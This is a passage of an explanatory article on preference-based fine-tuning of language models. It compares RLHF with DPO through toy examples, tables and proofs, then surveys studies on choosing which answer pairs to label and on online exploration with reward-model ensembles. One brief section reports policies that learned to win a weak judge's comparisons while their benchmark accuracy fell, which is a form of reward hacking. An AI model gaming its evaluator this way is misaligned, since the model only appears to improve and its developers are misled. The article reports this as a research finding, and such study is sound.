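| **Policy class too weak** | RLHF finds the best policy in its class; DPO can do worse | Either can win; if the two classes are equivalent, they tie |

When the reward and policy classes are both adequate, RLHF learns the true reward and then maximises the right objective. DPO also finds the best policy, because that policy is in its class and predicts people's choices perfectly.

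One small example, adapted from Shi and colleagues' proofs, can produce both unequal cases. A prompt has three possible answers: one formal, one casual, and one that awkwardly mixes the two. The formal and casual answers each have a reward of 12, and the mixed one has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1.

**The policy class is too weak.** Suppose the policy can adjust only how formal it is. The mixed answer's log-probability then always lies halfway between those of the formal and casual answers, so the policy can't make both good answers more likely than the mixed one. It can still favour one of them, but the example limits the log-odds between formal and casual to 4. If the policy favours the formal answer up to that limit, it gives the formal answer 87% of the time, the casual one 2% and the mixed one 12%.

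RLHF produces this lopsided policy (or its mirror image) because it earns more reward. DPO does not, because the policy's implicit rewards would predict that people prefer the mixed answer to the casual one 88% of the time, when they almost never do. The mirror-image policy would cause the same error with the formal answer. DPO's best fit makes all three answers equally likely.

**The reward class is too weak.** Suppose instead that the policy can take any form but the reward model can score only formality, so the mixed answer's reward must lie halfway between the other two. By the same argument, the best fit gives all three answers equal rewards, and RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it learns to split its answers between formal and casual.

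| | RLHF: formal / casual / mixed | Value | DPO: formal / casual / mixed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy class too weak | 87% / 2% / 12% | 9.9 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 8.0 |
| Reward class too weak | 33% / 33% / 33% | 8.0 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 11.6 |

When the reward model class and the policy class are both too weak, RLHF and DPO can still give the same result. If the classes are equivalent, meaning that every reward function in one corresponds to a policy in the other, both methods fit the same function to the same comparisons and end with the same policy. If one class is larger, either method can perform better, as examples from Shi and colleagues show.

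Some of these wins are accidental. In one example, the reward model can represent only one function, which wrongly rates one of the two good answers far below the other. This function fits people's choices worse than DPO's implicit reward does, but it happens to steer the policy away from the bad answer, so RLHF achieves a value of 0.729 against DPO's 0.667. In another example, a larger reward class lets RLHF learn rewards twice as large as the true ones, so its policy moves too far from the reference and loses to DPO, but only by about five millionths in value.

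### Online DPO

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO repeatedly draws new pairs of responses from the current policy, gets a preference for each pair, and updates the policy on the results.

This can help when the reward model and policy classes are both too weak. Suppose the same three answers have rewards of 24 for formal, 12 for casual and 0 for mixed, and both the reward model and the policy can depend only on formality. Offline DPO and RLHF then both produce a policy that gives the formal answer 59% of the time and the mixed one 28%, with a value of 15.6. They don't favour the formal answer more because they also have to fit the casual answer's wins over the mixed one, which a strong preference for formality would predict wrongly.

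With online DPO, the data changes as the policy leans towards formal answers. At the limit, comparisons between casual and mixed answers make up less than 2% of the pairs of different answers, instead of a third. This removes almost all the evidence against leaning towards formal answers, so the policy reaches 87% formal and its value rises to 20.3.

New data doesn't always make online DPO better than offline DPO. In the earlier example, where formal and casual are equally good and only the policy class is too weak, both end with the same equal probabilities. Shi and colleagues proved this for PILAF, a sampler that draws some pairs from two versions of the policy, one slightly further from the reference and one slightly closer. If the policy starts to favour either style, training on the new pairs moves it back towards equal probabilities.

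PILAF has a theoretical advantage when both classes are adequate, because it makes online DPO's loss approximate the true objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the current fit is poor, again because of the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve.

### Why the policy has the harder job

A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of each token also has to reflect how good the rest of the response is likely to be.

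Suppose a response has two words and only the second affects the reward. After a "risky" first word, the reference policy produces a second word with reward 2 half the time and reward 0 otherwise. After a "safe" first word, it always produces a second word with reward 1. With β = 1, a first word's value is the logarithm of the average of e^reward over the second words, which is 1.43 for the risky word and 1 for the safe one. The best policy therefore raises the odds of the risky word over the safe one by a factor of about 1.5. A reward model can score the response from the second word alone, but DPO has to learn the preference for the risky first word from the comparisons.

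Shi and colleagues conclude that, at the same size, a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too weak. This would help explain why developers can use small reward models. In its 2022 work on following instructions, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to help train a policy with 175 billion.

### Learning a simple reward from limited data

The same difference can affect how many comparisons each method needs, even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues studied responses of two tokens, each described by *d* features. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning it depends on only *k* of those features. A reward model can be fitted by searching for a solution with few non-zero weights, which makes use of this sparsity. DPO's weights for the first token must also include the expected value of the second, which depends on many features in their example,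 so the sparsity is lost.

One measure of accuracy is the average squared error in the predicted differences between rewards, over *n* comparisons. This error is of order *d*/*n* for DPO and *k* log *d* / *n* for a reward model limited to *k* non-zero weights. With *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 10, the natural logarithm of *d* is 9.21, so the errors are 10,000/*n* and about 92/*n*, ignoring constants. DPO would need about 109 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

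But finding the best ten features exactly means searching about 3 × 10³³ possible sets. A practical method instead penalises the total size of the weights, and its guarantee shrinks only with the square root of *n*:

| Comparisons | DPO | Reward model, exact search | Reward model, practical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0092 | 0.096 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.000092 | 0.0096 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.00000092 | 0.00096 |

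The practical method has the better guarantee at 10,000 comparisons but loses that advantage just above a million. The proof that no estimator can improve on *d*/*n* for DPO applies only when *n* is at least about *d*², or 100 million here. The separation has therefore been proven only for the exact search. The practical method might do better than its guarantee, which is only an upper limit.

The gap also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite research in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its available features. With 10,000 features, *k* would be between 420 and 750, and DPO would need only 1.4 to 2.6 times as many comparisons.

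The example is specially designed in other ways too. Each response in the data is a single token written twice, both methods receive the correct weights for the second token, and the proof doesn't directly extend to longer responses. If the policy instead chose each whole response at once, using a weighted sum of features, the two methods would need the same amount of data.

### Tests on a small language model

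Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. They first trained it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. An existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2 Large, served as the true reward. They then trained policies with RLHF and online DPO on 10,000 prompts, kept 2,000 for evaluation, and ran every experiment three times.

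The experiment weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer of the reward model.

| Condition | Reward used by RLHF | Trainable part of the policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | True reward | Everything | RLHF, with a growing lead as rewards increased |
| Weak policy | True reward | Later half of the layers | RLHF |
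| Weak reward | Restricted reward model | Everything | Online DPO |
| Both weak | Restricted reward model | Later half of the layers | Online DPO |

In the first condition, Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. The results fit the theory's prediction that large rewards make online DPO's loss function a poorer approximation of the objective. They attribute RLHF's worse performance in the last condition to a reward model that was weaker than the policy.

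These experiments compare idealised versions of both methods. In place of PPO, RLHF used a more stable method that trained the policy to match differences in reward. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities calculated from the true reward, while the restricted reward model learned from the dataset's safety comparisons. Some of DPO's lead in the weak-reward conditions may therefore come from better labels.

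A separate experiment tested the claim about sample size. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large either as a reward model or with offline DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for overall quality or for safety. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training comparisons. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. The result agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that sparsity was the reason, since the experiment didn't vary how many features the reward depended on.

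### From three answers to large models

Most of the results in the two-by-two table show only that an environment exists in which one method beats the other, not how often such environments occur or how large the gap usually is. A modern language model has billions of weights and can easily raise the probability of both formal and casual answers. Freezing half of GPT-2 deliberately creates a weak policy, but nobody has a simple test for whether a full-sized model's policy class is too weak for its task. Without such a test, a developer can't tell which cell of the table applies when picking a method.

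Shi and colleagues point to larger studies that fit their account. Swamy and colleagues studied Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that online training improved DPO only slightly when the policy was too weak. Razin and colleagues found that, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, DPO learned rewards less accurately than a separate reward model did. These studies support the general pattern, but real models differ in data, tuning and optimisation as well as in what they can represent.

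The original evidence favoured DPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, summaries from DPO beat human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 57% for PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead in that paper to a weak reward model, which was trained from GPT-2 Large for only three passes through the data.

Later studies have had mixed results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews one study that found PPO better after careful tuning, and another in which DPO could match it when trained on high-quality preference data. In the second study, better data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter less than the choice of preference data.

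The same review recommends a direct method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), for most developers. SimPO drops the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length so that long responses gain no advantage, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. According to the review, it consistently outperforms DPO. The review recommends PPO only when the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost and either the comparisons cover too few kinds of response or the policy has to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons.

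*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of this kind. The study kept the training procedure fixed and used reward models to score the comparisons in public datasets, then used the scores to build a smaller mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of tests. A reward model can therefore improve the results of a method that trains without one, by helping to choose the data.

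DPO is more stable to train than PPO, but according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, wrong labels can distort its policy and it can exploit response length. The survey describes sensitivity to wrong labels as the main obstacle to replacing PPO with DPO when there is a lot of noisy data.

Direct methods remained in use in 2025. According to Lambert, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO on written-out reasoning, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related method, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalised version on partly fresh data. DPO seems less common at the leading laboratories, and Lambert thinks this is because they have the resources for the extra engineering that online reinforcement learning requires. He thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, whereas online reinforcement learning often reaches higher peak performance.

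## Which pairs of answers to label for a language model

Anyone who collects preference data for a language model has to decide which answers to compare. If 30 language models each answer a prompt, there are 435 possible pairs. A developer with 60,000 prompts can't pay for labels on all 26 million pairs.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing one pair of answers per prompt. Two new rules that favour pairs with a large difference in quality produced much better training data for DPO than random selection did, while rules borrowed from dueling bandits did worse than random. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) take the seemingly opposite view that pairs of nearly equal quality are the most informative.

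### Estimating rewards with an ensemble

The prompts in the main experiment come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. The system then works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Predict a reward and an uncertainty for every answer.
2. Use a selection rule to choose two answers to each prompt.
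3. Have a judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, decide which of the two is better.
4. Retrain the reward predictor on all the labels so far.

The reward predictor is an ensemble of 20 small neural networks, called heads, that share an existing reward model with 4 billion parameters. The existing model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a reward. The average of the 20 rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

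The heads learn from the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, which determines only the differences between rewards. One head could score three answers 0, 1 and 2 while another scored them 10, 11 and 12. The two would agree on every comparison, yet the ensemble would appear very uncertain. A penalty in the training loss prevents this by keeping rewards centred on zero. A second penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads don't all converge on the same function.

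The ensemble gives an upper bound on the chance that answer A beats answer B:

upper bound = σ((r(A) + βs(A)) − (r(B) − βs(B)))

Here r is the average reward, s is its standard deviation, σ is the logistic function and β is 1 or 2. Reversing the sign of β gives the lower bound.

Three of the nine rules come from research on dueling bandits, but none of the three is model-free here. Double Thompson sampling, for example, draws rewards from the ensemble instead of keeping a separate record for each pair, so it relies on both utilities and a reward model. A table of wins would be useless because each prompt has 435 pairs and gets one label. Only the final DPO stage doesn't use a separate reward model.

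### Nine selection rules

Suppose a prompt has four answers and β is 1:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Five rules use these estimates:

- **Maximum uncertainty** (InfoMax) picks the pair with the widest gap between the bounds on its win probability. That is C and D, where C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The rule resembles Saha's MaxInP without the step that removes weak options.
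- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a reward for each answer at random from its range and takes the highest. It then redraws until a different answer comes first. The result here is always A and B.
- **MaxMinLCB** takes the answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, then the opponent most likely to beat it. It also picks A and B.
- **Double reverse Thompson sampling** (DRTS), one of the new rules, takes the highest answer in one draw and the lowest in another. It pairs D with either A or B.
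- **DeltaUCB**, the other new rule, takes the pair with the highest upper bound on its win probability. That amounts to pairing the highest upper limit with the lowest lower limit, so it picks A and D.

The other four rules don't use the ensemble. One picks two answers at random. The original UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of two Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and the larger model's answer is assumed to be better.

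### Results for policies and reward models

Melikidze and colleagues trained the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, on each dataset with DPO. They averaged its scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The starting scores were 0.506 for the language model and 0.290 for the reward model, and the last two columns show the gains.

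| Rule | Winner's average score (1–5) | Loser's average score (1–5) | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
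| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The team treats a difference of 0.008 after DPO as significant. By that standard, both new rules do much better than random pairs, and all three bandit rules do worse. The chat test, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for much of the average, but DRTS still leads without it, gaining 0.083, compared with 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random pairs.

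The order changes on RewardBench 2. DeltaUCB comes first, DeltaQwen falls from first to last, and maximum uncertainty moves slightly ahead of random pairs. The new rules' lead is also less certain there, because in five repeat runs DRTS gained an average of 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. Their averages after DPO were also lower, at 0.114 and 0.101, but still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The team had also tuned the five ensemble-based rules on these same benchmarks, an advantage that random selection didn't have.

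With DPO, the new rules produced better policies from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the bandit rules did from 60,000. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset. The method doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate answers, because thirty models still have to respond to every prompt, which took about 600 GPU-hours.

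### Why two strong answers make a poor training pair

Double Thompson sampling tended to choose two good answers for each pair, as its designers intended. Its winners scored slightly higher than those of DRTS, but its losers scored 4.58 out of 5, compared with 1.97 for DRTS. Low regret matters to people using a search engine, but a bad answer in a training set harms nobody, and DPO needs bad answers to steer the policy away from.

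Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn a lot from the difference between the two answers in a pair. They started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1. Both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model usually wrote, but it learned the direction of the difference and wrote far more than either contained. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed.

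Geng and colleagues then trained a model on answers from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap between the paired models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model with either of the next two made the trained model worse, and the probability of both the winning and the losing answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

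Random pairs in the table above differ by 0.96 points, but this gap isn't comparable with the one Geng and colleagues measured, so it doesn't show that random pairs differ by enough. Geng and colleagues subtracted one model's average score from another's, so prompts on which the smaller model did better reduced the gap. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the winners and losers separately, so every pair increased it.

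The range of available answers also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. Using only the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090 and required generating a third as many answers as the full pool. A lack of variety may also explain a negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where the model being trained wrote all the answers. Their rule chose prompts on which the model was uncertain and pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. It gave little or no improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update. They tried only one such rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

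Some of the trouble with close pairs comes from DPO itself. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO, which limits overfitting, and SimPO, which drops the reference policy:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
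| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

DRTS is still the best of these five, but random pairs are much closer, and double Thompson sampling matches them under IPO.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a similar dependence on the training method. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by score gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Smaller gaps gave worse results. But pairs with a gap below 0.5 became useful when they trained the model only to imitate the winning answer.

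### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun study a different task, in which each prompt already has two answers and the system decides which pairs to send to a person. The goal is a reward model that predicts the better answer in every pair.

The reward is a weighted sum of features. If *z* is the difference between two answers' features and *θ* is the list of true weights, the first answer is better when *z*·*θ* is positive. The system therefore has to get the sign of *z*·*θ* right for every pair. The best way to divide the labels among the pairs follows in four steps:

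1. After *t* labels, the error in the estimate of *z*·*θ* is very probably below c√(*z*ᵀH⁻¹*z* / *t*). The matrix H records the directions in which the labelled pairs differ. It weights each pair by its share of the labels and by the slope of the logistic curve at its true reward difference. The factor c grows only slowly with *t*.
2. The predicted sign is right if this error is smaller than the true difference, |*z*·*θ*|.
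3. The pair therefore needs about c² × *z*ᵀH⁻¹*z* / (*z*·*θ*)² labels in total.
4. The pair that needs the most labels determines when the system can stop, so the best shares are those that make the largest value of *z*ᵀH⁻¹*z* / (*z*·*θ*)² as small as possible.

Two older criteria leave out the denominator. G-optimal design minimises the largest value of *z*ᵀV⁻¹*z*, where V is H without the slopes, and so reduces the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which shrinks the whole region of plausible weights. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same shares achieve both.

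Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended the theorem to questions with more than two answers. Because neither criterion depends on people's preferences, their method can choose all its questions before collecting any labels. In a test on 2,000 questions with five answers each, it needed 150 rankings to match the next-best method's result with 500. With two answers per question, it needed 300 comparisons where the next-best methods needed 1,000. In both tests, the labels came from a simulated person who followed the same kind of model that the method fits.

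Ignoring the true differences can waste labels. Suppose each of ten pairs depends on a different feature, and nine have a reward difference of 1 while one has a difference of 0.1. Because step 3 squares the difference, the near-tie needs about 100 times as many labels as an easy pair. If one unit is the number of labels an easy pair needs, G-optimal design uses about 1,000 units to settle the near-tie, because it divides the labels almost equally. The new objective uses 109 units, of which 100 go to the near-tie.

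The true differences are unknown at the start. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm begins with a G-optimal design, estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose signs are clear and recalculates the shares for the rest. They also give a simpler rule, which always labels the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, meaning the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
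|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | ±1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | ±0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | ±0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose pair 1, although the sign of its estimated difference is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, would choose pair 3. The new rule chooses pair 2.

Like many of the guarantees for dueling bandits, the theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied.

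### Tests of near-tie selection

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which records people's choices between chatbot answers. They took features from a small language model with fixed weights, fitted a linear reward and chose pairs in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the reward predicted held-out choices more accurately when the rule chose the pairs than when random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design or two other methods did. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

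According to the theory, the same near-tie should be labelled repeatedly. Each pair in this dataset has one fixed label, so the test covers only the choice among different pairs.

They then used each fitted reward to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models both scored the new rule's choices higher than those of all five alternatives, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

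The main algorithm was tested separately on 100 artificial pairs, 40 of them close. It settled the signs of more pairs than any other method at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the others. It used its labels on the close pairs, which all depended on nearly the same features, and learned little about the rest. A selection rule therefore has to consider how much the existing labels already show about each pair, as well as how close the pair is.

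### Better policies or correct signs

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure success differently. Zhao and Jun count a wrong sign as one error whether the answers' rewards differ by 0.1 or by 5. A policy that picks the worse answer loses 0.1 in reward in the first case and 5 in the second.

Labels also serve different purposes in the two studies. If the ensemble gives one answer a 99% chance of winning, the label carries only about 0.08 bits of information, and a rule based on information gain would seldom select the pair. The pair is still useful to DPO as an example of what to write and what to avoid. The clearest evidence is DeltaQwen, which uses no labels and produced the best policy but the worst reward model. Geng and colleagues found the same for policies. The assumption that the larger of two small models always wins matched the verdicts of the language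 model GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. The policy trained on that assumption averaged 63.4 points on 11 benchmarks, against 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels.

RewardBench 2 is the closest to a shared test, because a reward model has to put answers in the right order. Reward models trained on the close pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling did badly there too. But both answers in those pairs were excellent, so a reward model would learn little from them about ordinary or bad answers. Zhao and Jun's rule would choose other kinds of pair once it had determined which answer in each close pair was better.

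*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes choosing pairs with small gaps even for DPO, but it measures the gaps by a trained policy's implicit rewards instead of a judge's scores. Two answers can have nearly equal implicit rewards but very different judge scores, so this advice may be compatible with choosing pairs with large gaps in quality.

The evidence so far favours labelling pairs with large gaps when the labels go straight into DPO, and unsettled near-ties when the aim is to predict preferences within a fixed set of pairs. Neither team tested the other's rule. Zhao and Jun also did not train a policy, and leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

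### What human raters might change

The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments scores each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average wins. The resulting preferences therefore always fit a utility function and can't form a cycle, so the experiments can't show whether a utility-free method would handle people's cyclic preferences better.

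The judge also always gives the same pair the same label, whereas people are less consistent, especially over close pairs. Human labels would probably be noisiest for double Thompson sampling and most reliable for the large-gap rules, which might widen the difference between them. People might also judge obvious pairs faster, but the study counts labels, not labelling time.

The judge matched 62.7% of a standard set of human judgments. It is also one of the 30 models in the pool, so it scores its own answers, and any bias towards them would affect the labels. The ensemble also starts with an advantage because it builds on a reward model already trained on many preferences. Melikidze and colleagues hope to reduce the cost of labels in specialist fields, where such a model may not exist and the first estimates could be much worse.

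A judge's benchmark score is a poor guide to the quality of its labels. One reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the chosen judge, but policies trained on the reward model's labels were much worse in early experiments. A policy can also learn to score higher with a judge without improving. With a weak judge, some of Oh and colleagues' policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the model they started from, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points.

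## Online training with an uncertain reward model

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, thirty fixed language models wrote the answers, and the policy learned from them only after labelling had ended. If the model being trained writes the answers itself, each label can change which answers people compare next. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how many labels this can save. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on simulated human choices, and their best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

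### One round of training

The reward model starts as a copy of Gemma with new output layers. One small network on top of it produces the reward that trains the policy, and a hundred others form an ensemble that estimates the uncertainty. Each member of the ensemble adds a trainable network to a fixed random one, so their predictions still differ where there is little data. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

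The 200,000 training prompts cover subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each round uses 64 of them:

1. Generate 16 responses to each prompt with the current policy. Each token comes from the five most probable ones, which makes the responses vary.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, have every ensemble member predict the chance that the first response wins. Select the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.
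3. Ask the simulated person to choose between the two.
4. Adjust the reward model and the ensemble to make the 64 choices more probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. Adjust the policy, using the updated rewards.

If half the ensemble gives a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half gives it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If every member predicts 50%, the variance is zero, although the result is just as hard to guess. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same verdict. The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral", so a person's choice between them would show which verdict they think is right.

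In step 5, each response gets a training signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other response in its pair, minus one half. The policy becomes more likely to produce responses with positive signals and less likely to produce those with negative ones. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights.

The policy learns from more pairs than the simulated person sees. For each labelled prompt, it learns from the compared pair and from a second pair, the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16. It also learns from two such high-low pairs for each of 64 new, unlabelled prompts. A round with 64 choices therefore trains the policy on 256 pairs.

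In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, DPO learned directly from the labelled pairs, so pairs chosen for their uncertainty made poor training data. Asghari and colleagues request labels for uncertain pairs but train the policy mostly on pairs with large estimated reward gaps.

### A nudge against collapse

Online RLHF often improves a policy for a while and then makes it much worse. Developers can return to an earlier version or slow the training down, but both remedies gave Asghari and colleagues a weaker final policy. Instead, they add a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

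signal = P(this response wins) − ½ + ε

Suppose the better response has a 70% chance of winning and ε is 0.05. Without ε, the two signals are +0.20 and −0.20. Adding ε raises them to +0.25 and −0.15, so the positive signal is stronger than the negative one. Two equally good responses each get +0.05 instead of zero.

The paper supports the nudge with experiments but doesn't derive why it works. The nudge may counteract a tendency, also seen in DPO, for training to lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Because it is a constant in the signal, its effect would cancel out on average if responses were drawn at random from the policy. Its benefit may therefore depend on deliberately using very good and very bad responses.

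Actively selecting pairs may also prevent collapse. Oh and colleagues found that it had little benefit in online DPO, except when they trained a small Gemma model to be harmless. In that case, random selection lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for stronger models.

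### Online learning and the choice of questions

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, all with reward models and policies of about the same size:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair to label | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Random | After all the choices |
| Periodic | Most recently trained policy | Random | From scratch every 25,600 choices |
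| Online | Current policy | Random pair from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |
| Online with directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain pair from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |

The measure of success was the win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the simulated person prefers the trained policy's response to the initial policy's. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and directed exploration did best. Offline training needed more than 200,000 choices to match the win rate that directed exploration reached with 20,000.

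An offline reward model is trained only on responses from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, the policy's responses become less like those in the data, and the estimated rewards become less reliable. Periodic training corrects this only at intervals. Directed exploration reaches 20,000 choices after about 313 rounds, before the periodic algorithm has trained its first new policy.

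The gap between the two online algorithms mostly reflects how much it helps to choose which questions to ask, because apart from the ensemble, they differ only in the size of the output network for the main reward estimate. A larger output network did not help the other algorithms.

The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret. Unlike the offline algorithm, the online one has the nudge and uses extra prompts without labels. It also learns from the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline algorithm trains its policy on random pairs. Some of the apparent benefit of online learning may therefore come from making better use of the reward model. Asghari and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, but they report the saving in labels only for the complete system.

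Tenfold is a large saving for this field. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. Some of the same researchers had previously tested exploration without updating the language model, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They got their best results from double Thompson sampling with a similar uncertainty model.

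### How tenfold becomes a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that one million choices with directed exploration would match one billion offline. They fitted this curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b

Here *n* is the number of choices, *a* is the number of choices at which the curve passes 50%, and *b* determines how quickly the share of lost comparisons falls as *n* grows. Multiplying *n* by ten reduces that share by 21% if *b* is 0.1 and by 40% if *b* is 0.22.

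Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline choices needed to match *n* directed ones grows as *n* raised to the power *b*(directed)/*b*(offline). This exponent must be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million.

The projection is sensitive to the ratio. The gain at one million choices would be about 430 if the ratio were 10% lower and about 2,300 if it were 10% higher. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts.

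The formula also depends on both win rates continuing to rise towards 100%. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline choices will match directed exploration, so the gain has no finite value. If directed exploration levels off first, the gain could be far below 1,000. The newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* (The Weekly Salt) finds the measured saving convincing within the simulation but advises caution about the projection.

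### Taking the reward model away

Asghari and colleagues also tried online methods that update the policy directly from the choices. The best of these beat offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF with a reward model. The reward-model version chose its pairs at random in this comparison, so its lead didn't come from directed exploration.

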